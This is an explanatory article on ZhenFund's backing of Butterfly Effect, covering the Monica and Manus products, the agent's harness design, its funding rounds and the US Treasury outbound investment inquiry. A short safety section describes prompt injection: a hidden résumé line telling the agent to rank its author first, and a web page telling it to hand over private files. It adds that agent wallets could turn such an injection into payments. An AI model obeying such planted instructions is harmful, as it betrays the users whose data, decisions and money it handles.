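# ZhenFund and Butterfly Effect, the company behind Monica and Manus

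## ZhenFund's early investment and the Monica years, 2011 to 2024

ZhenFund is a Beijing venture capital firm that specialises in being a start-up's first outside investor. Xiao Hong, a software entrepreneur who started out in Wuhan, founded Butterfly Effect in 2022. The company made Monica, a browser assistant that runs on other companies' AI models, and Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Manus came out in March 2025 and drew attention well beyond China. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy the business for a reported $2 billion or more, and in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale.

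ZhenFund backed Xiao before Monica and Manus existed. Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) also lists it among the investors who bought the company back from Meta for $2 billion. Butterfly Effect is the name of both a Beijing company and a later Singapore one. For the years up to 2024, it refers to the Chinese business, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan.

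### The fund and its method

Bob Xu (Xu Xiaoping), Victor Wang (Wang Qiang) and Anna Fang started ZhenFund in 2011. Xu and Wang had helped found New Oriental, a tutoring company that listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2006, according to The Wire China. After that, former students began asking Xu to back their ventures. He invested his own money until Sequoia China (now HSG, or HongShan) helped him set up a fund, according to Fang's account in Stanford GSB's *Anna Fang* (2023). Asia Society's *Victor Wang* names Sequoia China as a co-founder. The fund usually invests before there is a product. At that stage, Fang told Stanford GSB, "it's just an idea and a team, there's nothing to show", so she judges the people rather than the business model. To meet would-be founders early, ZhenFund runs hackathons, campus talks and a residence of three to five days.

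The case of Yusen Dai, now a managing partner, shows how investing in founders rather than a particular product can work. On ZhenFund's team page, Dai recalls that many venture capitalists turned his first team down before Xu gave it $200,000. The project failed within six months, and the founders used the remaining money to start Jumei, an online retailer. Jumei listed in New York in 2014 at a value of $4 billion and later lost 90% of it.

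A seed round is the first outside investment in a young company, usually small and made before there is much revenue. An angel investor is someone who puts in money at that stage. The post-money valuation is the value put on the company including the money just invested, so $1 million at a post-money valuation of $10 million buys 10%. Later rounds are named by letter, starting with Series A, and the lead investor in each normally negotiates the price. The company issues new shares in each round, which dilutes the older holders. If a later investor buys 20% of the company, a 10% stake becomes 8% unless its owner invests more to maintain it. Most seed investments return little, so a seed fund depends on the few companies that grow very large. This gives it a reason to keep its shares when it receives a modest offer.

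### Two founders ZhenFund already knew

Ji Yichao, later Butterfly Effect's chief scientist, was a teenager when investors found him. He had written Mammoth, a web browser for the iPhone, while at school. ChinaTalk's *Manus*, a newsletter profile from the time of the agent's launch, says that Zhou Kui of Sequoia China spotted him and introduced him to Xu, who invested 1.5 million yuan (roughly $240,000 at 2012 rates) and let him build what he liked. Ji founded Peak Labs in 2012 with backing from ZhenFund and Sequoia China. ChinaTalk also says he dropped out of high school at 17, but AI Proem's *'Mens et Manus', the story of Manus. Its brains and hands*, which retells a three-hour interview with Ji, says he graduated, with special permission to skip the classes he disliked.

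He later worked on Magi, a project to build a knowledge graph (a store of facts and the links between them) that would keep learning. The engineering was sound, but the business failed. According to *What Peak Ji talked about before Manus Meta acquisition*, a blogger's notes on his interview, Ji had underestimated how much the established search engines benefited from their data. Early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, also shocked him, because one general model that took plain-language prompts could compete with many specialised systems of the kind he had been building. This probably partly explains his later distrust of what he calls the "model lottery", in which a company spends heavily on a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data, on which other products are built) and may lose and have nothing to sell, or win and still have no product that anyone pays for.

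Xiao studied at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, where he says his grades were poor. He built tools for the messaging app WeChat with classmates who were better engineers. In 2015 he launched Nightingale Technology, whose Yiban Assistant helped people manage WeChat accounts. According to ChinaTalk, ZhenFund was an early backer of the tool.

In 2019 Xiao moved on to the business version of WeChat with a second tool, Weiban Assistant. He had some luck when a rival, WeTool, shut down in 2020 and its customers needed a replacement. According to ChinaTalk, Sequoia China and the e-commerce software firm Youzan both offered to invest, but Minglue Technology, a Chinese data company, bought Weiban. Xiao left Minglue in 2022 to start again.

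ZhenFund also backed Xiao's next company. In March 2025 Xiao told Tencent Technology, a Chinese news outlet, that the fund had put everything it earned from his last company into the new one; ChainCatcher's *Manus founder reveals financing information for the first time* (2025) relays the interview. The fund's first investment in the new company, which had little to show at the time, was therefore in effect a rollover of that gain. ZhenFund credits the investment to Yuan Liu, a Wuhan-born managing partner who joined the fund in 2014. Neither the size of the gain nor the size of the investment is public.

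Besides investing, ZhenFund may have helped the company recruit. Xiao said that investors helped bring in Ji and Zhang Tao, the product head, in 2023. (ChinaTalk says Ji joined in late 2022.) Zhang had led product at Beyond Lightyears, the AI start-up of Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan. ZhenFund counts Wang among the founders it has backed. ChainCatcher does not say which investors made the introductions. But ZhenFund was the only investor in the first round, according to Xiao, and it had known Ji for a decade, so it is the obvious candidate.

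### Monica

Xiao told an interviewer in January 2024 that he had "remained cautious" about AI in the autumn of 2022, when excitement about GPT-3.5 was building. He then concluded that a company without a large business behind it should not try to build a foundation model, and that in China the big cloud computing firms would end up providing such models as a service. That left products for a smaller company to build. This fitted the view of Liu, who argued in a 2022 interview on ZhenFund's site that technology should be a means and that products should serve needs.

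Monica began as a simple browser extension of the "ChatGPT for Google" type. Because it ran inside the browser, it could send a model the text of the page the user had open along with the request. This was its main advantage over a chatbot in a separate window. *Xiao Hong (Red)* (立委, 2025), a listener's summary of Xiao's long conversation with the podcaster Zhang Xiaojun, describes Monica as a step from typed instructions to awareness of context, because it could detect that someone was reading an article and offer to summarise it. Monica also translated text and helped with writing.

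The second idea was to offer every major model in one place. In the spring of 2023 Xiao noticed the growth of Poe, an app from the question-and-answer site Quora that gave access to several companies' chatbots. He concluded that a well-made "shell" around other people's models could be a real business. Monica added all the leading models in the first half of that year because users were asking for them. People in the industry call such a product a wrapper, usually as an insult, since it has no foundation model of its own and the model makers can copy it. Ji made much the same point more kindly when he compared Monica to sashimi, which is only as good as the raw fish.

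Monica's customers were individual consumers outside China, mainly in North America, Japan and South Korea. Xiao said he chose them because the overseas consumer market looked larger and easier to make money in than the domestic one. Monica's website came in more than a dozen languages, including Persian and Ukrainian, and did not mention that the company was Chinese. None of the founders had lived abroad for long, and Xiao joked that their English had peaked in high school. Monica also depended on models from American developers such as Anthropic, which do not offer them in China, so it could hardly have made China its main market. ChinaTalk suggests that this is why Monica's site appeared to be blocked there.

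According to the same profile, Monica's free extension asked for broad access to the browser, including permission to log keystrokes. Xiao described the data it gathered as critical and said it would set the company apart from competitors. Users who wanted page summaries may not have expected their data to be used for that purpose.

Ji described Monica as a source of cash and stability, and AI Proem calls it a cash cow, but neither gives user or revenue figures. Their account is believable because the company seems to have run for about two years on Monica's income and a modest amount of investors' money, and could afford to drop a large project halfway.

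### ByteDance's offer and the turn to an agent

Early in 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to buy the company for a reported $30 million. It wanted to fold the team and technology into Doubao, its own AI assistant. Xiao refused, for reasons that are not well documented. ChinaTalk observes that Monica would have lost its separate place in the market in a sale. AI Proem repeats a story that ByteDance would not raise its offer because it thought the company was worth no more.

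The refusal mattered a good deal to ZhenFund, which needed a few very large successes. If it had owned a hypothetical 10%, a $30 million sale would have returned only $3 million. Investors and founders often disagree about such offers, since $30 million can be life-changing money for a founder. There is no record of what ZhenFund advised, but Xiao had already sold one company, which may have made a second early exit less tempting.

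He still needed something larger than an extension. The team first spent about six months on the idea of building its own browser with AI at the centre. (AI Proem dates this to 2025, but the browser came before the agent, which was on sale by March of that year, so it must have been 2024.) The argument for a browser was that an extension always depends on somebody else's platform, and even one as widely used as Grammarly, the writing checker, stays tiny compared with the browser it runs in. The team abandoned the idea because nobody could say what the new browser would do for people that Monica did not already do.

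In October 2024 they began work on Manus, inspired by Cursor, an American code editor in which a model writes and changes the code. According to 立委's summary, Xiao saw Cursor as the next step after Monica in a sequence that began with templates to fill in, then moved to chat, to an assistant that knows the context, to one that writes code to solve a problem, and finally to an agent that carries out a whole task and reports back. Many Chinese start-ups were trying to build a local equivalent of Cursor. Ji said his team wanted to make something new, for people who were not necessarily programmers but would pay well for a tool that saved them work.

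Xiao also advised founders to guess what models would be able to do next, build a product for that ability, and wait for a model that had it. This is a sensible strategy for a company with no model of its own, provided the guess is right and the company's cash lasts until the model arrives.

### The rounds before Manus, and ZhenFund's share

Published accounts of the early financing differ. The most common account is that ZhenFund led a seed round in 2023 and that Tencent and HSG joined in a Series A in November 2024. Xiao's account, from the day after the Manus launch, describes two rounds totaling just over $10 million, and Fortune (2025) found the same total in several Chinese outlets. These two accounts are broadly consistent. ChinaTalk gives a different sequence, with ZhenFund's backing in 2022, a Series A led by Tencent and Sequoia China in 2023, and another round at the end of 2024.

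| Round | Date | Investors | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2023 in most accounts; 2022 in ChinaTalk | ZhenFund | Unknown | Unknown |
| Series A | November 2024 in most accounts; 2023 in ChinaTalk | Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund, Wang Huiwen | Unknown; just over $10 million for both rounds together | Nearly $100 million at the end of 2024, according to ChinaTalk |

Xiao was best placed to know how many rounds he had closed, so ChinaTalk most likely counted the second one twice. If so, Tencent and HSG invested in a company with an apparently profitable extension and an agent project about a month old, at roughly three times the price ByteDance had offered earlier that year.

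Neither ZhenFund nor Butterfly Effect has published the size of ZhenFund's stake, but the reported figures put rough limits on its dilution. If the second round raised at most $10 million at a post-money valuation of about $100 million, the company sold no more than a tenth of its shares. The next round, led by the American firm Benchmark in the spring of 2025, raised $75 million at a valuation of around $500 million, or about 15% of the company. A seed investor who sold nothing would have kept at least three-quarters of its original percentage through both rounds (0.90 × 0.85 is about 0.77), not counting dilution from any shares set aside for employees. ZhenFund also bought more shares in the second round, so it should have kept slightly more.

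Caixin Global describes Benchmark as the largest shareholder before the Meta deal, which also suggests an upper limit on ZhenFund's stake. If Benchmark owned only what it bought in that round, it had 15% at most, and ZhenFund had less. This inference is weak because it would mean that none of the three founders held more than 15%, which would be unusual for so young a company. Benchmark may have bought existing shares as well, or Caixin's source may have meant the largest outside investor. In either case, ZhenFund's share was still smaller than Benchmark's, but the 15% limit is only a guess.

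## The Manus launch of March 2025 and how the agent works

Butterfly Effect released Manus on 6 March 2025 as an invitation-only preview. In the launch video, Ji called it "the first general AI agent" and showed it screening résumés, researching property and analysing stocks. The video drew more than a million views in about twenty hours. KrASIA's *The next DeepSeek?* dates the launch to 5 March, probably because of the time difference between China and the United States.

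The company gave early access to selected YouTubers and people with large followings on X. Everyone else needed a code. According to ChinaTalk, resellers were reportedly listing codes at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $14,000), though it was unclear whether anyone paid that much. KrASIA reported that codes sold for "thousands of dollars", and the lowest price in press reports was a little over $1,000. Asking prices are weak evidence of what buyers paid, so the lower figures are probably more accurate. The scarcity was good publicity, but the company also seems to have been short of computing power, since Manus slowed down as more people used it.

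### One task from request to finished file

ForkLog quotes an early user who sent Manus a zip file on 20 candidates for chief executive and felt "transported six months into the future". A user might upload a file like that and ask for a ranked shortlist.

For each task, Manus first starts a separate sandbox, a virtual Linux computer in the cloud with a browser, a file system and a command line. The sandbox software comes from E2B. *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, a case study by Tizkova on E2B's site, reports that a new sandbox starts in about 150 milliseconds. The Manus team had first tried Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolation, but it took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked the full functions of an operating system.

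The request then goes to a planner agent, which splits it into subtasks. In this case, they might be unpacking the archive, reading each résumé, choosing the criteria, scoring the candidates and writing up the result. Executor agents carry out the subtasks with 27 tools, including ones for opening web pages, running commands and editing files.

An executor works in a loop. The model receives the context, which consists of its instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and a record of the steps so far. It picks one action, such as a command to unzip the file. The sandbox runs the command and returns the result, in this case a list of 20 file names. The harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions) adds the action and the result to the end of the context and calls the model again. The next action might open the first résumé, and a later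 one might look up a former employer on the web. If a site requires a password or proof that the visitor is human, the agent can stop and ask the user to step in.

Because the model receives real results, it can correct a mistaken assumption. Heise's *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search* describes a test in which the request named the wrong version of Ubuntu, the variety of Linux in the sandbox. Manus checked the machine and replied with the correct version.

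When the work is done, the agent saves the shortlist, perhaps as a spreadsheet with a short report, for the user to download. The user doesn't have to watch it work. A tester writing for the United Nations University (UNU) asked for a critical analysis of Meta's Llama 4 model, went for coffee and found a detailed report about fifteen minutes later. According to Manus, that was also the average time per task in April 2025. Its version 1.5 cut the average to just under four minutes by October. An idle sandbox goes to sleep. According to Manus's January 2026 guide, the company may delete the sandbox after 7 days for free users and 21 days for Pro subscribers, but it puts the finished files into a new sandbox if the user returns.

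### The models and the harness

Like Monica, Manus ran on other companies' models. Early users got Manus to reveal some of its system files, which suggested that it used Anthropic's Claude. On 10 March Ji confirmed on X that the product used Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models (Rai, Zhu and Chan, 2025, *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*). Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. The company did not explain what each model did.

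Butterfly Effect's own contribution was mostly the harness. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes the team's initial choice between training its own agent model from open-source foundations and building on the ability of the best existing models to work from whatever text they receive. After his experience with GPT-3, Ji chose to build on existing models. The team could then ship improvements in hours instead of weeks, and a better model from a supplier would improve Manus too. The team still had to decide what goes into the context at each step, which Ji calls context engineering. By July 2025 it had rebuilt its framework four times.

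Much of the essay is about cost. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its supplier charges for each one. An agent reads far more than it writes because it has to reread the whole context before every action. Manus averaged about 100 input tokens for each output token. But if the beginning of the context is exactly the same as last time, the supplier can reuse its calculations for that part. With Claude Sonnet, reused input cost $0.30 per million tokens, compared with $3 for new input.

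Ji puts the average task at about 50 tool calls. If a résumé task of that length starts with 5,000 tokens of context and each step adds 1,000, the model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 6,000 at the second and 54,000 at the fiftieth, for a total of 1,475,000. At the full price, that costs $4.43. With perfect reuse, only 54,000 of those tokens are new, and they cost 16 cents. The other 1,421,000 cost 43 cents. The total is then 59 cents, a more than sevenfold saving, not counting the model's own output or any fee for storing the calculations.

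The saving is easy to lose, because changing a single token forces the model to recompute everything after it. Ji gives the example of instructions that begin with the time to the second. They differ at every call, so the résumé task costs $4.43 again. The team therefore keeps the opening fixed and only adds to the end. It also leaves every tool's description in place, even when a tool isn't useful at that moment. The harness stops the model from choosing that tool by ruling out the tokens that would name it.

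A few large web pages or PDFs can also fill the context, and models tend to get worse as it grows, even within their official limit, a decline usually called "context rot". Manus therefore uses the sandbox's files as memory. It can drop the text of a résumé from the context, keep the file's location, and open the file again later. Ji prefers this to summarising because nobody can tell in advance which detail will matter ten steps later. He was still changing the design months later. Schmid (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports on a webinar in which Ji discussed context rot.

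A model can also drift from its goal over 50 steps. Manus writes a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as it completes items, mainly to repeat the plan at the end of the context, where the model is more likely to take it into account. Manus also leaves failed actions in the context, though many developers would remove them. Ji found that a model is less likely to repeat a failed action if the command and its error message are still there.

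Ji warns in the essay that when Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, the context fills with near-identical steps, and the model tends to keep copying the pattern when it no longer fits. He says this leads to drift, overgeneralisation and sometimes invented facts. His remedy is to vary the wording and layout of new entries slightly. The older text stays the same, so earlier calculations can still be reused. Ji gives no error rates to show how well the remedy works, which would matter to an employer because a candidate near the end of the batch could be judged more on the previous fifteen résumés than on their own.

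### Benchmark claims and the charge of hype

The company said that Manus beat Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, on GAIA, a benchmark that tests general AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. A typical GAIA question takes several steps of searching, reading files and reasoning, and has one short answer that is easy to check. A good score is evidence that an agent can find facts and combine them. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can write a good long report or rank job candidates well, because those tasks have no single right answer.

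Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, came to a different view after trying Manus. In Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters* (2025), he said he would pick Deep Research "any day" for research, but he was more impressed by how Manus used a browser. Manus navigated a booking on the website of Amtrak, the American passenger railway, on its first attempt, a task OpenAI's Operator agent had consistently struggled with. Ball judged Manus the best general computer-using agent he had tried, though he had given it only two tasks and saw it lose track in one and fall into an endless loop in the other.

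Rai and colleagues reported that other testers complained of slowness, crashes and factual mistakes. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called Manus "a half-finished product" and suspected that the company had rushed it out to attract investors. But the immunologist Derya Unutmaz praised its results, even though it took longer than Deep Research.

Some of the disappointment came from a poor comparison with DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose cheap and capable model had alarmed American technology investors in January. DeepSeek trains its own models and publishes papers about them. Manus belonged to what TechTalks' *What is Manus, the AI agent taking on OpenAI Deep Research* (2025) calls the application layer, the products that other companies build on top of such models. Butterfly Effect released Manus without code, model weights or a detailed technical paper.

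The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was the harshest critic, writing in *AI #107* that there was "very little there there in that Claude wrapper". In his view, the company had tuned Manus for a few uses that influencers would like, was losing money on each task and was breaking its suppliers' terms of service. He thought other companies had agents at least as good and were sensibly holding them back until they worked. Programmers also began copying the product, and the newsletter Superhuman AI reported that some were using Manus itself to build an open-source alternative.

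Ball accepted most of the facts. He saw no technical breakthrough, and he too expected later agents from the big laboratories to overtake products like Manus. But he thought existing models had been good enough for such an agent for some time, and as far as he knew, nobody else had released one that worked as well. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in a post quoted by The Current that if Manus was real, the models were already smart enough and the advantage lay in prompting, tools, workflow and testing.

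Ji's essay gives this reply some support. Two companies can rent the same model at the same price, and the one with the better harness may pay a fraction as much for a task. That advantage may not last, since Ji published the methods for anyone to use. For ZhenFund and the other investors, the company's value depended on whether the team could keep improving faster than others copied it, while buying access to the models it relied on from firms that sold competing agents. Mowshowitz was probably right about the March 2025 preview, which was unreliable and oversold, but he was too dismissive of the company, which had an annual revenue run rate of $125 million by December.

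### Privacy and safety

Résumés are full of personal data, and it was unclear who would hold it. Axios' *New Chinese AI agent draws DeepSeek comparison* (2025) quotes the privacy writer Luiza Jarovsky, who asked where the servers were and whether any data went to China. A ChinaTalk reader noticed that the terms of service named a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., but most of the engineers were then in China.

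Prompt injection was a more technical worry. A model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so someone can hide an order in a document that the agent will read. A job candidate could add a line in white type telling the agent to rank them first. A malicious web page could contain an instruction to hand over the user's private files. Ball found no public account of any tests against this and would not trust Manus with his payment details. He still applauded the company for releasing the product, because he thought developers would find the real weaknesses only through use. Mowshowitz thought no sane person would use the product for the tasks where it had any advantage. Ball also pointed out that bills in more than 15 American states, none of them in force at the time, covered hiring among other uses and would have required an employer to write an impact assessment before using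 such a tool.

The sandbox limits some of the damage the agent can do. According to Manus, nothing the agent does inside it, including wiping the disk, can affect other tasks or reach the user's account data. The sandbox doesn't protect the files the user put there or stop the agent from sending them somewhere else. Anyone the user invites to collaborate on a task can also access its files through the agent.

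In March 2026 Manus gained a desktop feature called My Computer, which lets the agent work outside the sandbox and read, edit and manage files on the user's own machine (Poddar, 2026, *Meta's Manus drops desktop AI*). A mistake could make the user lose their only copy of a document.

### Manus 2.0 and Cue

Butterfly Effect released Manus 2.0 on 28 September 2026 with a new harness called Cascade, which starts each project with little in the context and brings in specialised abilities as needed. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system, took 28.2% less time and cost 32% less to run. Those figures come from "one tested configuration", which the announcement does not describe, so they may not hold for other work.

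Users can now set a task to start when something happens, such as an email arriving, and can buy a permanent cloud computer for projects that must run constantly. The desktop app, renamed Manus Studio, has tools for editing video and making games. A single task can also use hundreds of sub-agents. For the résumé job, that might be a better remedy than varied wording, since an agent that reads only one résumé has no pattern to copy.

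Cue, a separate app released the same day, lets agents do more on a user's behalf. Each agent has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. It can take calls, pay for things within a budget the user sets and work with other agents in a group chat. Cue was free at launch but required an invitation code, as Manus had eighteen months earlier. Because agents have wallets, a hidden instruction in a prompt injection attack could now lead to a payment, though the budget limits how much one agent can lose.

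A day later the company introduced Manus Flex, which lets customers connect their own account with a model supplier. Future AGI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta among the choices. Customers pay the supplier directly for the model and pay Manus for the other services a task uses, such as hosting. Flex is the clearest test so far of the claim that the harness is the product, since its customers could use the same model with a competing agent.

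Manus still competes with its own suppliers, as it did in 2025, when the alternatives were Operator, Deep Research and Anthropic's Computer Use. Poddar names OpenClaw, another agent that works on the user's own computer, as a rival to the desktop app. Manus (2026) publishes comparisons on its site with OpenClaw, and with Replit and Lovable, which build websites and apps from plain-language descriptions.

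## The Benchmark round, the US Treasury inquiry and the move to Singapore

In late April 2025, seven weeks after the Manus launch, news outlets reported that Benchmark had led a $75 million round in Butterfly Effect at a valuation of about $500 million. Benchmark is a Silicon Valley venture firm that makes relatively few investments and was an early backer of eBay, Uber and Snap. ZhenFund, Tencent and HSG reportedly invested again, and Benchmark partner Chetan Puttagunta joined the board. The company later confirmed the $75 million and the board seat but not the valuation, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the Meta sale.

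### The shares and the price

The investors have not published how they divided the $75 million. The newsletter Interconnected guessed that Benchmark put in about $60 million and that ZhenFund, HSG and Tencent supplied the rest. An investment of $60 million would have bought Benchmark 12% of the company if the $500 million valuation included the new money, or 10.4% if it did not and the company was therefore worth $575 million after the round.

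If ZhenFund had owned, say, 10% of the company, it would have had to buy 10% of the new shares, for $7.5 million, to avoid dilution. Interconnected guessed that the three earlier investors together bought a fifth of the new shares. That would have been enough for all three to keep their percentages only if their combined stake was a fifth of the company or less.

Chambers also reports that Xiao held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. If he held a similar share of the parent company, Benchmark was not its largest shareholder, and Caixin Global's description of Benchmark must refer to outside investors.

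Interconnected called the price low. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, was worth $4 billion at the time, and Cursor's maker was rumoured to be raising money at a $10 billion valuation. The newsletter suggested that there might be a "geopolitical discount", meaning that Butterfly Effect had to sell its shares cheaply because few American firms would invest in a Chinese AI company. But it acknowledged that Manus had much less revenue than either company, which probably explains part of the gap in valuation.

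It defended the investment as rational, arguing that an early-stage fund expects many failures and that political trouble is just one more way for an investment to lose all its value. This slightly understates the risk, because $60 million would have been 14% of the $425 million fund Benchmark was investing from.

### Criticism from other investors

Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote on X that the investment "makes zero sense". Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund wrote that he was not calling Benchmark's partners Chinese assets, but that they were "def assets to China". Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) quotes both posts. Benchmark was also going against the trend, since Sequoia Capital had separated from its Chinese arm, now HSG, after years of similar criticism.

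Interconnected dismissed many of the critics as lobbyists posing as venture capitalists. Bill Gurley, Benchmark's best-known partner, had argued in April that limits on chip exports would speed up Chinese AI, but whether an American firm should fund it is a different question. At a Senate hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, declined to say whether such investments helped the United States and instead talked about attracting talented people to America.

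Semafor's reporter defended the deal more directly, arguing that $75 million does not buy much AI research, though he still wanted the government to vet it. This defence is weak under the government's own reasoning. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) argues that American investment is often worth more than the money because it also brings prestige, management help and introductions to other investors. Benchmark's name and its board seat are good examples.

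### What the Treasury rule covers

The Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025. Under it, the US Treasury bans some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology and requires investors to notify it of others. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

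Benchmark clearly had to comply with the Treasury rule. ZhenFund, as a Beijing firm, probably did not, but the rule can apply to Americans who invest in a foreign fund that they expect to back Chinese AI companies. A passive investor who commits no more than $2 million is generally exempt.

The Treasury does not approve deals in advance. Investors have to work out for themselves whether the rule applies and, if a deal requires notice, notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the maximum civil penalty as $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. For a $60 million investment, that would be $120 million. Under the rule, the Treasury can also make an investor sell its shares if the deal was banned, but not if the deal only required notice.

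The rule applies to investments in a "covered foreign person", usually a Chinese person or company that does one of the listed kinds of work. A company counts as Chinese if it is registered or headquartered in China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or mainly run from there. A company elsewhere also counts if Chinese citizens, companies or state bodies hold at least half of its shares, votes or board voting power. A holding company that does none of the listed work can still fall under the rule if it has a stake in a company that does, and that company accounts for more than half of the holding company's revenue, profit or spending.

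For AI, the listed work is developing a system that meets one of these conditions:

| Condition | Investor must notify the Treasury | Investment is banned |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Designed for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use; or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or intended for it |
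| Calculations used in training | More than 10²³ | More than 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ for a system trained mainly on biological sequence data |

The Treasury set the lower computing threshold low enough to catch the smaller large-scale models that developers had released by late 2024.

"Developing" a system means working on it at any stage before mass production, including design and "substantive modification". Manus counts as an AI system because the definition includes any software that runs on a model. But a company that builds software on someone else's model counts as a developer only if it designs or substantively modifies that model.

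### The lawyers' case for Benchmark

On 9 May 2025, Semafor reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the rule covered its investment and, if not, why not. Several large US law firms had already told Benchmark that it did not. They argued that Manus was a wrapper with no model of its own, and that the company was not really Chinese because its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands. Proskauer, a law firm with no reported involvement, identified the same two issues and said that such questions can be difficult to answer.

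The wrapper argument works well for Claude. Butterfly Effect rented the model from Anthropic and built a harness around it without changing it. Semafor pointed out that Ji had written of "emergent capabilities" in the agent, and that better reasoning techniques might advance AI without any training. Even if that is true, the rule depends on a system's purpose and training, so clever use of an unchanged model would not make Butterfly Effect a developer. Manus also doesn't fit the purposes in the table, since the company designed it for office work and research.

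The fine-tuned Qwen models are a bigger problem. Benchmark's lawyers acknowledged that Manus fine-tuned some of the models it used. The U.S. Treasury treats a change as substantive if it advances or repurposes what a model can do; routine maintenance, for example, doesn't count. Training a general model to do a particular job inside an agent sounds like repurposing. The rule does exempt fine-tuning for a company's own internal, non-commercial use, but Manus was a commercial product. The exemption also suggests that fine-tuning can count as substantive, since there would otherwise be little need for it.

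The computing threshold probably doesn't help Benchmark. Fine-tuning takes little computing power, but the U.S. Treasury adds together the training of all the models in a system, including both models when a developer transfers knowledge from one to another. By the same logic, the total for a fine-tuned Qwen model should include its original training. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.9 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is 19 times the threshold for notice and about a fifth of the threshold for a ban. The company has not said which Qwen models it used, but the larger ones were probably in that range.

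A very strict reading would also count Claude's training, which might push the total over 10²⁵ and mean the deal was banned rather than only requiring notice. That reading seems unlikely to be right, because Butterfly Effect did not modify Claude. More plausibly, Benchmark could make the investment but should have notified the Treasury. This depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the models, which only the company knows.

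In 2024 Ji had published a series of open models intended to reproduce o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, at a cost he compared to that of dozens of high-end Nvidia chips. He described his own time and money as limited, so it may have been a personal project. If Butterfly Effect paid for it, the claim that the company did not train models would be weaker.

The Cayman argument is much worse. Where a company is registered is only one of the tests, and Butterfly Effect was run from China when Benchmark invested. It would also have failed the ownership test. The U.S. Treasury gives the example of a company that is registered, headquartered and run outside China but has half of its shares in Chinese hands, and it counts that company as Chinese. The round sold at most 15% of Butterfly Effect, and its founders and known earlier investors were Chinese. (Chambers could not verify the Cayman company in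 public records, but its existence would make no difference.)

The lawyers also pointed to employees in the United States, Singapore and Japan, and to data stored outside China on Western companies' servers. Neither fact changes the result, because the rule defines a Chinese company without regard to where it keeps its data or whether it has some staff abroad. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) also concludes that Manus apparently fell under the rule before the investment.

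### What happened to the inquiry

Benchmark had not replied to the Treasury when Semafor published its story, and both declined to comment. The deal's closing date is not public, but if it was after 9 April, Benchmark still had time to file a notice within the 30-day limit.

Semafor linked the inquiry to the public criticism, but Benchmark was not the only firm contacted. A week later, Foreign Investment Watch's *Outbound enforcement has started; Treasury contacting U.S. investors* (2025) reported that officials were contacting venture capital and private equity firms to learn how they had considered the rule before investing. A lawyer's written opinion, even a wrong one, would help a firm answer that question.

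The Treasury has announced no finding against Benchmark, and there is no public record of a fine or a forced sale. Attention to the matter in Washington largely faded after the company moved to Singapore. Global Finance's *Meta’s Recent Acquisition Worries Chinese Regulators* says the move eased American regulators' concerns. But the Treasury keeps most of what investors submit confidential, and an investor that files a notice should expect only an acknowledgment. Officials may have accepted the lawyers' argument, or Benchmark may have filed a notice that was never made public.

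Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. According to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*, the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then. An American firm that made the same investment in 2026 would therefore face the same tests as Benchmark. The Act does not cover Benchmark's deal because it excludes transactions completed before 18 December 2025.

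The definitions in *50 U.S.C. § 4589* still cover any company run mainly from China. The current rule already covers companies that the Chinese state controls, and the Act adds those under the "direction or control" of a Chinese company or a senior political figure. The Act also keeps a 50% test, although the Internet Governance Project describes the "direction or control" test as a replacement for the fixed ownership threshold. The 50% test covers Chinese companies, the state and senior political figures, but not ordinary Chinese citizens, whose shares count under the current rule.

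This could matter for a company run from Singapore by Chinese founders who own much of it. It might fall outside the new ownership test but still meet the control test, depending on how the Treasury defines control. The wrapper question is also open, because the Act lists AI systems among both the banned and the notifiable technologies but leaves the technical limits to the Treasury.

### The move to Singapore

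Earlier in 2025, before the inquiry, several local governments in China offered to invest in the company, but the founders refused because they feared government ties would bring scrutiny in Western markets. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore in June, according to Trivium China's *Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?*, and the three founders relocated around the same time.

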